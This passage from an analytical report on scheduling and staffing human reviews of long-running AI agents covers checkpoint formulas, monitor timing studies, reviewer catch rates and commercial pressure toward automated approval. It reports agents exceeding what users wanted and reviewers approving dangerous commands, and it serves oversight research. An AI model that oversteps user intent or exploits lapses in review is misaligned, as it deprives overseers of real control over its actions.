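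In the best pattern in that study, a person intervened six times at carefully chosen points, which produced seven acceptable papers, compared with five when a person had to approve all 23 stages. But the six interventions included joint work on the hypotheses and the draft as well as approvals, so the result reflects what the person contributed as well as when. A difference of two papers is also weak evidence with only ten topics.

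### If each review covers only new work

A handoff review normally covers only the work done since the last checkpoint. If the last review comes at the end of the job, a given number of reviews therefore takes the same total time however the checkpoints are spaced. Luo and Ding's reason for widening the gaps then no longer applies, and the gaps should be nearly equal, as in their result for reviews that take negligible time.

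Some reviewers do reread everything. Adding their rereading time to the rework formula makes each gap longer than the one before by vM, which is 24 minutes on the invoicing job. The schedule with the least total time has ten reviews, with gaps growing from 2.2 hours to 5.8. Rework and review then take 22.7 hours in total, compared with 23.5 hours for ten equal gaps.

Widening the gaps saves less than an hour, even under the assumption that favours it most. Reading only new work, at ordinary 2-hour intervals, brings the total down to 12 hours. A team whose late reviews are getting slower should first try to make rereading unnecessary, for example with tests that show whether new work has broken anything already approved. A reviewer who rereads only a tenth of the earlier work should lengthen each gap by about 2.4 minutes, which is too little to notice.

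Widening gaps also conflict with a limit on episode length. The last gap of 5.8 hours, for example, would break a four-hour limit. For a given number of reviews, equal spacing keeps the longest gap as short as possible.

### Letting the run set the interval

A schedule fixed in advance checks a run that is going well as often as one that is failing. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the two need different intervals between checks. The study used an automated monitor instead of human reviewers, a second language model that read the coding agent's recent work and gave it advice. The agent and the monitor ran on older models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2.

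The researchers first ran the agent without a monitor on 300 software problems, and it solved 145. They then ran it again with a check every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. Of the problems it had failed before, it solved 23.87% with checks every 3 steps but only 14.19% with checks every 15. The interval made little difference on the problems it had solved before, and it still solved at least 88.28% of them at every interval.

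The researchers sorted the problems by how an earlier run had ended, but the outcome isn't known while a job is under way, so their tool, Cadence, estimates it from the latest check. Cadence starts with a gap of 5 steps between checks. If the monitor finds nothing worse than a minor issue, the next gap is 2 steps longer, up to 20. If it finds a serious issue, it discards the agent's proposed step and the gap returns to 5.

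With a different coding model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, this tool raised the share of problems solved from 17% to 42.33%. Most of the gain came from what the monitor did rather than when it did it. The researchers also tried the same monitor, with the same power to discard steps, at fixed intervals:

| Checks | Problems solved | Checks per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 42.33% | 5.9 |
| Every 3 steps | 45.67% | 12.5 |
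| Every 5 steps | 42.00% | 8.0 |
| Every 7 steps | 33.33% | 5.1 |

The adaptive schedule matched the results of checking every 5 steps with about a quarter fewer checks. Checking every 3 steps did slightly better than the adaptive schedule, but the difference was not statistically significant and it took twice as many checks. Adaptive timing mainly reduces the number of reviews, which suits teams with few reviewers. But it works poorly if the gaps between checks grow too fast. When the researchers lengthened the gap by 6 steps after each good check instead of 2, the share solved fell to 34%.

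Adapting the interval between human reviews makes sense if a rejection helps predict errors in the rest of the job. Suppose half of a team's jobs are easy, with an error every 32 hours on average, and half are hard, with one every 2 hours. The team can't tell them apart at the start. If the first two-hour stretch contains an error, the probability that the job is hard rises from 50% to 91%. If the stretch is clean, it falls to 28%, and after a second clean stretch to 13%. The best interval is 1 hour for a hard job and 4 hours for an easy one, so the first few reviews help the team choose between them. If all the jobs have the same error rate, one error doesn't help predict the next, and the interval should stay the same.

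Zhou and colleagues' model can start with a published accuracy figure for each kind of step, adjust it after every success or failure, and recalculate the remaining checks.

A team can also trigger extra reviews between the scheduled ones, for instance when tests keep failing or the agent repeats itself. Such triggers miss errors that produce no visible signs of trouble. Wang and colleagues tested another monitor that gave advice only when the agent's actions matched set patterns of trouble. It gave no advice in 35 of the 152 tasks that the agent failed. In many of those 35 tasks, the agent had repaired the wrong piece of code or fixed only part of the problem. An invoicing agent using the wrong rounding rule would also show no signs of trouble.

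Liu and colleagues describe a trigger that pauses the job for human review when the system's estimated uncertainty is high, and pauses it less often at stages where the reviewer has usually approved the work. They did not test this feature separately in any of their seven patterns. Pausing less often because of past approvals is risky, since a reviewer who has stopped reading carefully also approves nearly everything. A safer design lets triggers add reviews but never cancel scheduled ones.

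### Steps that cannot be undone

Some checkpoints belong at a particular step whatever the error rate. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends concentrating human attention before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects people other than the user. Zhou and colleagues likewise propose compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, even if the agent is usually accurate. Jarmak similarly recommends placing human checkpoints where there is evidence that stepping in can still change the outcome.

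People who use agents every day seem to accept this kind of check. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) studied users of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on their own machines. One user let it handle outreach messages under a single rule, "nothing sends without a human", and decided only whether to send them. Users disliked having to approve a step they had already authorised, or getting a request where they couldn't answer it.

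Suppose the invoicing agent will switch live customer data to the new database at hour 31. With reviews every two hours, the nearest ones fall at hours 30 and 32. Moving the hour-30 review to just before the switch adds about 7.5 minutes of expected rework, which is trivial compared with the benefit of catching a fault before it reaches customers.

### Choosing a schedule

A team should first place a checkpoint before every step it cannot undo. It can then space checkpoints evenly through the rest of the job, using the calculated interval or the limit on episode length, whichever is shorter, and move each of these to the nearest natural break.

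A team should place checkpoints closer together early in a job only if its own records support doing so. If agents sometimes misunderstand the job, only the first checkpoint needs to move earlier, by qM hours. If errors per hour are many times more frequent early in the job, the team should calculate separate checkpoint intervals for the early and later parts. If late reviews take longer because people reread old work, the team should reduce the rereading before changing the schedule.

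Condition-triggered gaps suit a team whose jobs vary widely in difficulty and whose reviewers catch most errors. The gap should shorten at once after a serious error and lengthen slowly after clean reviews, without exceeding the limit on episode length. A team that can't yet tell whether its reviewers catch most errors should shorten the gap after a serious error but not lengthen it after clean reviews.

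For the invoicing job, with a 10% chance of a misunderstanding and a four-hour limit, this puts the first review after 1.2 hours and later ones about every two hours, including one just before the switch at hour 31. If a reviewer finds a serious error, the next two stretches last one hour each. If both are clean, the two-hour gaps resume.

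## Staffing the reviews and keeping them effective

A schedule works only if someone is free to review each handoff and finds the errors in it. Both become harder when a team runs many jobs at once, because the same few people have to review all of them.

### From an interval to a headcount

With checkpoints every two hours, the invoicing job takes 21 minutes of human time for every two hours of agent work, or 10.5 minutes per agent hour. If N agents are working at any moment, the number of reviewers they keep fully busy is

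N(F/L + v)

with F and v in hours. For 20 agents on jobs like this one, that gives:

| Checkpoint interval | Review minutes per agent hour | Reviewers kept fully busy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 33 | 11 |
| 1 hour | 18 | 6 |
| 2 hours | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 hours | 6.75 | 2.25 |
| 8 hours | 4.9 | 1.6 |

A real team needs more people than this. Twenty agents that each make an error every 8 hours make 2.5 errors an hour in total. If each error takes 15 minutes to explain and correct, that occupies another 0.6 of a reviewer. If meetings and other work leave reviewers six hours of an eight-hour day, the 2-hour interval needs 5.5 people instead of 3.5, including the time for corrections.

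Agents can also run at night. Reviewing 20 of them around the clock at 2-hour intervals would take 588 hours a week, or about 20 people at 30 hours each. Most teams would probably let the chains stop overnight instead. Each agent then does at most two more hours of work after the reviewers go home, and up to 20 handoffs are waiting in the morning. Four reviewers starting at 9:00 would clear them by 10:45.

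### Why waits grow sharply near full use

On paper, four reviewers can handle a load of 3.5. But they would be busy 87.5% of the time, and handoffs would often have to wait. For a single reviewer, the standard queueing formula for the average wait is

W = Sρ/(1 − ρ)

where S is the average length of a review and ρ (rho) is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With 21-minute reviews, the waits are:

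| Share of time busy | Average wait before the review starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 21 minutes |
| 70% | 49 minutes |
| 80% | 1 hour 24 minutes |
| 90% | 3 hours 9 minutes |
| 95% | 6 hours 39 minutes |

Handoffs arrive unevenly. Three may come within ten minutes, and the reviewer can clear the backlog only in time that would otherwise be free. A reviewer who is busy 50% of the time has 30 free minutes an hour, and one who is busy 95% of the time has three. The formula assumes that handoffs arrive at random and that some reviews take much longer than others. If every review took exactly 21 minutes, the waits would be half as long.

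Handoffs wait much less when reviewers share one queue. If four reviewers each covered five agents alone, the average wait would be almost two and a half hours. If all four took the next handoff from a shared queue, the average would be 31 minutes, according to the formula Erlang developed for telephone exchanges. Adding a fifth reviewer to the shared queue would cut it to about 5 minutes.

However, a reviewer who takes whatever comes next may never have seen the job. If that adds five minutes to each review, the load rises from 3.5 reviewers to 4.3, which is more than four people can do. A compromise is to give each job two reviewers who know it, so either can take the next handoff.

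### Idle agents or unapproved work

While a handoff is in the queue, its chain can either stop or continue. Those waits assume that all 20 agents continue, so new handoffs keep arriving at the same rate however long the queue gets.

If chains stop, the queue limits itself, because a waiting agent produces nothing new to review. For 20 chains with 2-hour intervals and a shared queue, the corresponding formula gives:

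| Reviewers | Average wait | Agents working at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71 minutes | 11.3 |
| 3 | 17 minutes | 15.1 |
| 4 | 5 minutes | 16.5 |

Even with no queue, only 17 of the 20 agents would be working, because each chain stops during its review. A stopped agent uses almost no computing power, so the main drawback is delay. With three reviewers, the 40-hour job takes about 53 hours of staffed time.

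If agents keep working while they wait for review, they produce ten handoffs an hour. Three reviewers can handle only about 8.6, so the backlog reaches 11 handoffs by the end of an eight-hour day and keeps growing. Four reviewers can keep up, but an agent still works for an average of 52 minutes before it gets an answer, with 31 minutes in the queue and 21 in review. An error in the handoff also spoils the work done during that wait. A wait of W hours adds W/M hours of rework per agent hour, which comes to 4.3 hours over the invoicing job.

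Letting the agent continue during review avoids the delay of stopping at all 20 checkpoints, which is about 8.5 hours even with four reviewers, and nearly four out of five stretches contain no new error. But the agent then works for L + W hours beyond the last approved state. With a 2-hour interval and a 4-hour limit on episode length, the episode exceeds the limit whenever the reviewer's answer takes more than two hours. The review also becomes advisory in Jarmak's sense, since a rejection arrives after the next agent has already built on the work, and a reviewer who knows that a rejection will discard three hours of new work has a reason to approve.

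Chains should therefore stop by default. A team in a hurry could let an agent continue in a separate copy of the project, where every step can be undone, as long as it stops at the episode limit.

### What happened when developers wrote more code

Software companies have already run into this problem, because coding agents increased the amount of code faster than the number of people who could review it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, interactive agents that work alongside the developer, and autonomous agents that finish a task alone. For developers who had adopted all three, the increase shrank at nearly every step from writing code to releasing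 it:

| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Interactive agents alone raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

The economists explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose a stage receives an amount X of AI-written work and an amount H of human effort, with equal weights. Its output is then

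Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. Doubling the AI-written work then raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but output has a ceiling with any weights unless human effort increases.

Review is one of the human stages in this model, but the evidence for a review bottleneck is indirect. Some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing, and a count of releases doesn't measure how much each contains. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months.

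In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) looked at reviews directly, comparing firms that adopted AI tools at different times. They used data from Jellyfish, a company that tracks engineering work for its customers. In the August version, which covers 718 firms, coding agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Completed tasks did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions.

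The November version covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports its results after the adoption of agents:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Completed tasks | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Active review | +58.5% |
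| Labour spent on reviewing | +43.4% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |

"Active review" probably includes time when the author is revising and nobody is reading. If 36% more pull requests had each taken 58.5% more effort, review labour would have more than doubled. The 43% increase in labour implies only about 6% more effort per pull request. Most of the extra labour therefore seems to come from the greater number of pull requests, and most of the extra delay from waiting.

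The same data suggest that firms can't easily fix this by hiring. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and new employees need time to learn it. In the economists' five-year simulation, software output rises by 57.8% if reviewing stays at its present speed and by 341.4% if it speeds up as fast as coding does.

Woodruff had expected most teams to respond by approving work without reading it, but he withdrew that claim after seeing the results. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, which suggests that the extra reviewing caught much of the extra bad code. But he points out that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that the study has no data on outages.

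Open-source projects showed the opposite trend. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after their projects started using agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened among 228 developers in projects without agents, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends. But the developers in this second group may have used AI tools privately. Demirer and colleagues avoided that problem by taking their comparison group from a year earlier.

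Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

### Adding the catch rate to the formula

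The square-root rule assumed that every review finds every error. Let d be the catch rate, the probability that a review finds an error that is present. An average error spoils L/2 hours of work before the first review. Every review that misses the error adds another L hours. On average, (1 − d)/d reviews miss it before one finds it, so the spoiled work comes to

L/2 + L(1 − d)/d = L(1/d − 1/2)

The overhead per agent hour is then F/L + L(1/d − 1/2)/M, which is lowest at

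L* = √(FM/(1/d − 1/2))

When d is 1, this reduces to √(2FM). For the invoicing job it gives:

| Catch rate | Best interval | Overhead for the 40-hour job | Reviewers for 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 hours | 10 hours | 3.5 |
| 80% | 1 hour 38 minutes | 12.2 hours | 4.1 |
| 50% | 1 hour 9 minutes | 17.3 hours | 5.3 |
| 25% | 45 minutes | 26.5 hours | 7.6 |

More frequent reviews only partly make up for less thorough ones. If the catch rate falls from 100% to 50% and the interval stays at two hours, the overhead doubles from 10 hours to 20. Shortening the interval to 1 hour 9 minutes saves less than three of the 10 added hours. If reviewers could catch every error by reading for another 15 minutes each time, the team would do better to keep the two-hour interval and read for longer, which would bring the overhead to 15 hours.

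The formula overestimates how often later reviews find missed errors, because it assumes every later review has the same chance of finding them. A reviewer who reads only new work may never look at the wrong rounding rule again, and one who didn't recognise it as wrong the first time probably won't the second time. Extra checkpoints don't help with an error the reviewer can't recognise. A second reviewer with different knowledge might catch it, as might a test that compares the program's totals with invoices the company has already checked by hand.

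Errors made near the end of the job go through fewer reviews. With a 2-hour interval and a 50% catch rate, about one finished job in four would still contain an error that spoils later work, even if each review had an independent chance of finding it.

### When more reviews catch fewer errors

The formula also treats the catch rate, d, as fixed, but it may depend on how many reviews each person does. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors at 2-hour intervals. If the team halves the interval and the catch rate drops to 50%, rework stays at 7.5 hours and the number of reviews doubles. If the catch rate drops to 40%, rework rises to 10 hours.

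A team could make this worse by following the formula. For example, the team might measure a catch rate of 50% and shorten the interval from 2 hours to 1 hour 9 minutes. If that increases the review load by half, and the same reviewers rush and catch only 25%, the formula then gives an interval of 45 minutes.

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic measured how well people catch dangerous actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

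Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, since it used the study to support making automated checks the default in its own product. Its automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The test environment may also have made people less careful than usual, because they had no projects of their own to lose. If the dangerous prompt did not appear at a random point, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

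Neither 13.6% nor 5% is a sensible value of d for a handoff review, because both figures come from permission prompts. A reviewer who spends 21 minutes on each handoff can finish at most 23 in a day. Anthropic's usage data suggest that people treat larger decisions differently. Users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The high approval rate is not in itself a sign of carelessness, since most prompts are probably harmless and a plan contains more to disagree with. Still, a handoff review is more like judging a plan than answering a permission prompt. That could change if the interval shrank to a few minutes and each review covered only a handful of actions.

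### Effort when errors are rare

Shorter intervals also leave reviewers with less to find in each review. With an error every 8 hours on average, a 2-hour stretch contains a new error 22% of the time, but a half-hour stretch only 6%. Reviewers who find nothing in most reviews may reasonably conclude that careful reading is a waste of time.

They would be partly right. In Lijo's model of checking, the amount of time worth spending is

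V* = κ ln(q/q†)

κ is again the average time it takes to find an error, q is the probability that the work contains one, and q† is the error rate below which checking isn't worth the time. If κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours, q† is about 0.85%. A tenfold fall in the error rate then justifies checking for 11.5 fewer minutes.

This is efficient only if the reviewer knows the true error rate. In the same example, a reviewer who believes the work is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes on each task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once missed errors are counted. A reviewer who believes it is ten times less reliable loses only about 7 minutes. When nobody knows the error rate, overestimating it wastes less time than underestimating it.

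In the experiment with financial briefs, Lijo also varied the true error rate and told the AI reviewer what it was. The instructions set each lookup of a figure at 3 minutes and each missed error at 10 hours, so checking everything was worthwhile only above an error rate of 4.5%. At 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three-quarters of its reviews. At 5%, it checked every figure in 54% of them, and from 10% up it did so in all of them. It rarely checked only some of the figures.

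In the experiment's arms where drafts had a 30% error rate, every missed error came from a review that had not looked at the line that would have exposed it. All 20 reviews that did look at such a line corrected the figure, so the misses came from a lack of effort rather than ability. Reminding the reviewer to be careful had little effect. When Lijo told it that the error rate was 3% but that it should treat claims about past performance as unverified, 26 of the 40 reviews called the figure unverified and then checked nothing.

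These reviewers were copies of one AI model following explicit prices, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave. But human studies of visual search have found a similar pattern. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues described the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Reading code differs from scanning pictures, and nobody has measured how strong the effect is in handoff reviews. Still, it suggests that the catch rate could fall as agents improve, even if reviewers are no busier.

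### Signs of overload

The approval rate is the easiest sign to track, but it doesn't show whether reviewers are missing errors or the agent is making fewer. On the invoicing job, reviewers who caught every error would approve about 78% of 2-hour stretches. If they approve 95%, counting only errors in the new work, either they catch less than a quarter of the errors or the agent makes one only about every 39 hours instead of every 8. Missed errors call for fewer or better reviews, while a lower error rate calls for a longer interval between reviews.

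Time per review gives some indication of whether reviewers are reading carefully. A team that has fitted F and v knows that a 2-hour stretch should take about 21 minutes to review. If reviews take 21 minutes in the morning and 9 in the late afternoon, or get shorter whenever the queue gets longer, reviewers are probably skimming. A general fall in review time is harder to interpret because, as Woodruff notes, it can come from either better tests or careless approval. A target for review time would reward both equally, so a team should use the figure only as a warning.

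A team can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors. Someone puts a known error into a copy of a handoff, sends the copy through the normal queue, and removes it as soon as the review is over. Airport security services similarly project images of fictional weapons onto X-ray screens. The reviewers should know that the team plants errors but not when. Planting also makes errors more common, which gives reviewers more reason to look for them.

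A team with 20 agents and 2-hour review intervals does about 80 reviews a day, so planting an error in 5% of them gives 20 results in a week. If reviewers catch 14 of the 20 errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 88%. The best review interval is about 1.5 hours at the estimated rate, and between 1.1 and 1.8 hours across that range. One week of planted errors is enough to set the review interval, but not to detect a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 60%.

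The kind of error a team plants matters as much as the number. In Lijo's experiment, the reviewer caught 89% of wrong figures that came from another company, which left a visible duplicate in the brief, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds of error. A team that plants syntax errors will learn little about whether its reviewers would notice a wrong rounding rule. The team should keep a list of real errors that reviewers missed, because these are the best models for planted ones.

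If the catch rate falls, the team should first reduce the load on each reviewer. It can run fewer chains, add reviewers who know the work, or lengthen the interval between reviews if the episode limit allows it. With 20 chains, going from 1-hour to 2-hour intervals frees 2.5 reviewers. A team already at the episode limit can only run fewer chains or add reviewers. At 2-hour intervals, four reviewers can take on 16 working agents instead of 20 if their utilization is to stay below 70%, and fewer once they have to spend time on corrections.

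## Why commercial pressure lengthens episodes and lightens reviews

Running fewer chains and adding reviewers both cost money. Raising the limit on episode length saves money immediately, while companies discover the errors it lets through later or never. Companies therefore have an ongoing incentive to let agents run longer and to check less of their work.

### One check for a whole chain

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of this choice. It is separate from the GitHub study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. In the model, a firm has a fixed sequence of steps to complete. A person can do a step by hand, an AI can do it and a person can check the result, or an AI can do it and pass its output straight to the next AI step. The paper calls a run of AI steps with a single check at the end an "AI chain". In this report, an AI chain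 counts as one episode rather than a chained agent system, because no person reviews anything until the last step is done.

In one example, an AI finds the data for a business question, analyses it and drafts a report. The data scientist who asked for the report reads only the draft.

Let t be the human time needed to instruct the AI and check one attempt, and let qᵢ be the probability that the AI gets step i right. The chain succeeds only if every step does, and the person repeats it until it succeeds. The expected human time is therefore

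t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Adding a step makes failure more likely but doesn't lengthen the check. Suppose an attempt takes 10 minutes of human time and the AI gets each step right 90% of the time. Checking two steps separately takes 2 × 10/0.9 = 22.2 minutes on average. Chaining them and checking once takes 10/0.81 = 12.3 minutes. The chain fails almost twice as often as a single step but saves nearly half the human time.

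The saving can be large enough that a firm gives the AI a step that a person does better. Suppose a third step sits between those two, and the AI gets it right only 70% of the time. A person could do it by hand in 12 minutes, while the AI would need 14.3 minutes of human time, so on its own the step should go to the person. But all three steps take 34.2 minutes if the person does the middle one and 17.6 minutes as a single chain, so the firm removes the person from the step where the AI is weakest.

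In the paper's model, chaining steps also changes who does the checking. The worker needs only enough skill to manage the chain's last step, even if the earlier steps would have required more. In one example, the first step needs a skill level of 5 and the second a level of 2. As the AI improves, costs fall slowly until the AI reaches a threshold. The firm then hands over both steps and keeps only the less skilled worker. A real firm might similarly keep its checkpoints through several AI upgrades and then drop several at once. On the invoicing job, the last reviewer might be someone who can see that the invoices print correctly but knows nothing about tax rounding.

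That arrangement is safe only if the final check exposes errors from every earlier step, and the model assumes that it does. In the model, an error that the reviewer misses costs the firm nothing.

### How long the cheapest chain gets

If all steps are alike, a chain of n steps takes t/(nqⁿ) of human time per step. This is lowest where the slope of ln n + n ln q is zero:

1/n + ln q = 0, so n* = −1/ln q

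At 90% reliability, the chain that needs the least human time per step has about 9 steps, and that time falls from 11.1 minutes to 2.9. At 99%, it has about 99 steps and needs 16 seconds of human time per step. In both cases the whole chain succeeds only about 37% of the time, so the person rejects nearly two attempts in three. Chains this long make sense only if the sole consequence of a failed attempt is another check.

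If errors occur at a constant rate, −1/ln q steps equals M hours of agent work. The cheapest interval for the invoicing job would then be 8 hours, instead of the 2 hours that the square-root rule gives. If the agent became ten times as reliable, the interval would grow tenfold, to 80 hours, compared with a factor of about 3.2 under the square-root rule.

The two rules differ because the chain model treats agent time as free. To put a price on it, let p again be the number of agent hours that one human hour is worth, and suppose that a failed episode starts again from the beginning. Each sound hour of work then costs (pF + L)e^(L/M)/L, which is lowest at

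L* = ½[√((pF)² + 4pFM) − pF]

When pF is small compared with M, L* is close to √(pFM), the square-root rule for a reviewer who can't find where the work went wrong. As pF grows, L* approaches M.

| Value of a human hour | Best interval, M = 8 hours | Best interval, M = 80 hours | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent hour | 1.3 hours | 4.3 hours | 3.4 times |
| 4 agent hours | 2.4 hours | 8.5 hours | 3.6 times |
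| 25 agent hours | 4.6 hours | 19.5 hours | 4.2 times |
| 100 agent hours | 6.4 hours | 33.9 hours | 5.3 times |
| Agent time is free | 8 hours | 80 hours | 10 times |

Proportional growth also requires that checking a long chain take no longer than checking a short one. If agent time is free but the reviewer reads everything, taking 15 minutes plus 3 minutes per agent hour, the same formula applies with F/v = 5 hours in place of pF. The best interval is 4.3 hours for today's agent (M = 8) and 17.7 hours for the better one (M = 80). Full reading roughly halves the best interval for today's agent and cuts it by more than three-quarters for the better one.

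Longer episodes and lighter reviews therefore reinforce each other. A firm whose reviewers look only at the final output gains more from long episodes, and the longer the episode, the more time a reviewer saves by not reading it.

### Whether firms already chain steps

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues took about 18,000 tasks in 872 occupations from O*NET, a US government database of jobs. They used Anthropic's records of Claude conversations to label which tasks people do with AI, and had GPT-5-mini put each occupation's tasks in a plausible working order.

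Tasks done with AI tended to follow one another. The average run was short, at 1.45 tasks, but longer than when the economists shuffled the task order 1,000 times. Among similar tasks in different occupations, having an AI-executed task immediately before or after raised the probability of AI use by 4 to 6 percentage points, after controls for the type of occupation or activity. An AI-executed task two places away made almost no difference. Occupations with scattered AI-suitable tasks also used AI for a smaller share of their work than occupations with the same share of suitable tasks in clusters.

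This is evidence that AI use clusters, not that firms removed checks to save review time. The conversations came from many different people, so nobody observed one worker's AI passing its output from step to step. Two neighbouring tasks count as a chain even if a person carefully reviewed both. When the economists counted only tasks labelled as automated, the effects of neighbouring tasks shrank and often lost statistical significance. Occupations also differ in how much work is done on a computer, which affects both a task and its neighbours, and the controls may not fully account for this. The economists don't call the relationships causal.

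### How long agents run in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to measuring episodes. It reports the length of a turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests the decline may be due to new users, who doubled the user base by mid-February, and to people returning from holiday projects to narrower work tasks.

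Only one turn in a thousand is longer than the 99.9th percentile. The median stayed near 45 seconds throughout, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was roughly stable. The study therefore documents a change only in the most ambitious uses. A turn is also an imperfect measure of a checkpoint interval, because a user can send the next instruction without reviewing what the agent did.

Outside data look similar. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding sessions that open-source developers agreed to share, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. Two developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* said their longer runs lasted 15 to 25 minutes. The 2-hour episodes on the invoicing job are already exceptionally long by these standards.

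People also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by a user's 750th session. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, though people who stay for 750 sessions probably differed from the rest at the start. The explanation also doesn't apply to an agent that runs while its user is asleep.

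Some of the extra autonomy may reflect skill. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, across about 400,000 sessions, a novice's prompt typically led to 5 actions and an expert's to 12. Someone who knows the subject can specify more work at once. But Anthropic's autonomy study found that, on its programming interface, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on complex ones, where more can go wrong.

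Figures from later in 2026 show heavier use, but they don't update those percentiles. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured the total daily time that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, worked for each person. The median OpenAI employee had 2.5 hours of agent work on 11 June. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours, up nearly 88% since 7 April. Totals can exceed 24 hours because several agents work at once, so they don't show how long any one agent ran without a check. Among the heaviest users outside OpenAI, daily totals rose by about 25% on organisational accounts and 50% on individual ones.

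*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic post, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Permission prompts counted as interruptions, so removing them would lengthen the gaps even if people reviewed finished work as often as before. A better example of a long episode is an agent at Nuro, the self-driving company, which ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three pull requests for the morning. The five research agents in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before producing a draft, with no research advice from a person. Runs as long as a working day are possible, but nobody has published figures on how common they are.

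### Automated approval becomes the default

Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported that auto mode required an administrator's approval when it first appeared in March 2026. Five months later, on 14 August, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

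Many users had already stopped approving actions, so for them auto mode added a check. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

Auto mode may have weakened review for careful users. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The automated check missed 17% of them. Anthropic writes that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". It has since strengthened the check, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

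The commercial argument for the change was higher output. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at Team and Enterprise customers that had adopted it ship about 25% more pull requests. The announcement doesn't describe the comparison group or adjust for who chose to adopt auto mode. Teams with good automated tests and clearly specified tasks have the most to gain from fewer prompts, and they would probably ship more code under any setting. A keen user may also adopt auto mode and start assigning more work to agents in the same week. In either case, the 25% would include differences that auto mode didn't cause.

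Nor is a pull request a finished product. In the GitHub study, releases rose far less than pull requests did.

The August change of default could provide better evidence. Anthropic could compare people whose setting changed with people whose setting stayed the same, before and after the change, or it could switch accounts at random. Either method would measure the effect of removing permission prompts, not of removing handoff reviews.

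### Where the pressure comes from

Human time is the most obvious source of commercial pressure. If the price of an agent hour halves while wages stay the same, p doubles and the best interval under the square-root rule grows by 41%, even though the agent is no more reliable. Running several agents at once adds to the pressure. In the week that Johnston and colleagues examined, more than a quarter of OpenAI employees who use Codex had at least five agents working at once at some point. Outside the company, about two-thirds of users never ran two at once. A person with five agents on 2-hour intervals would receive a handoff every 24 minutes and spend 21 of those minutes reviewing it. With 8-hour intervals, reviews would take only about 24 minutes of each hour.

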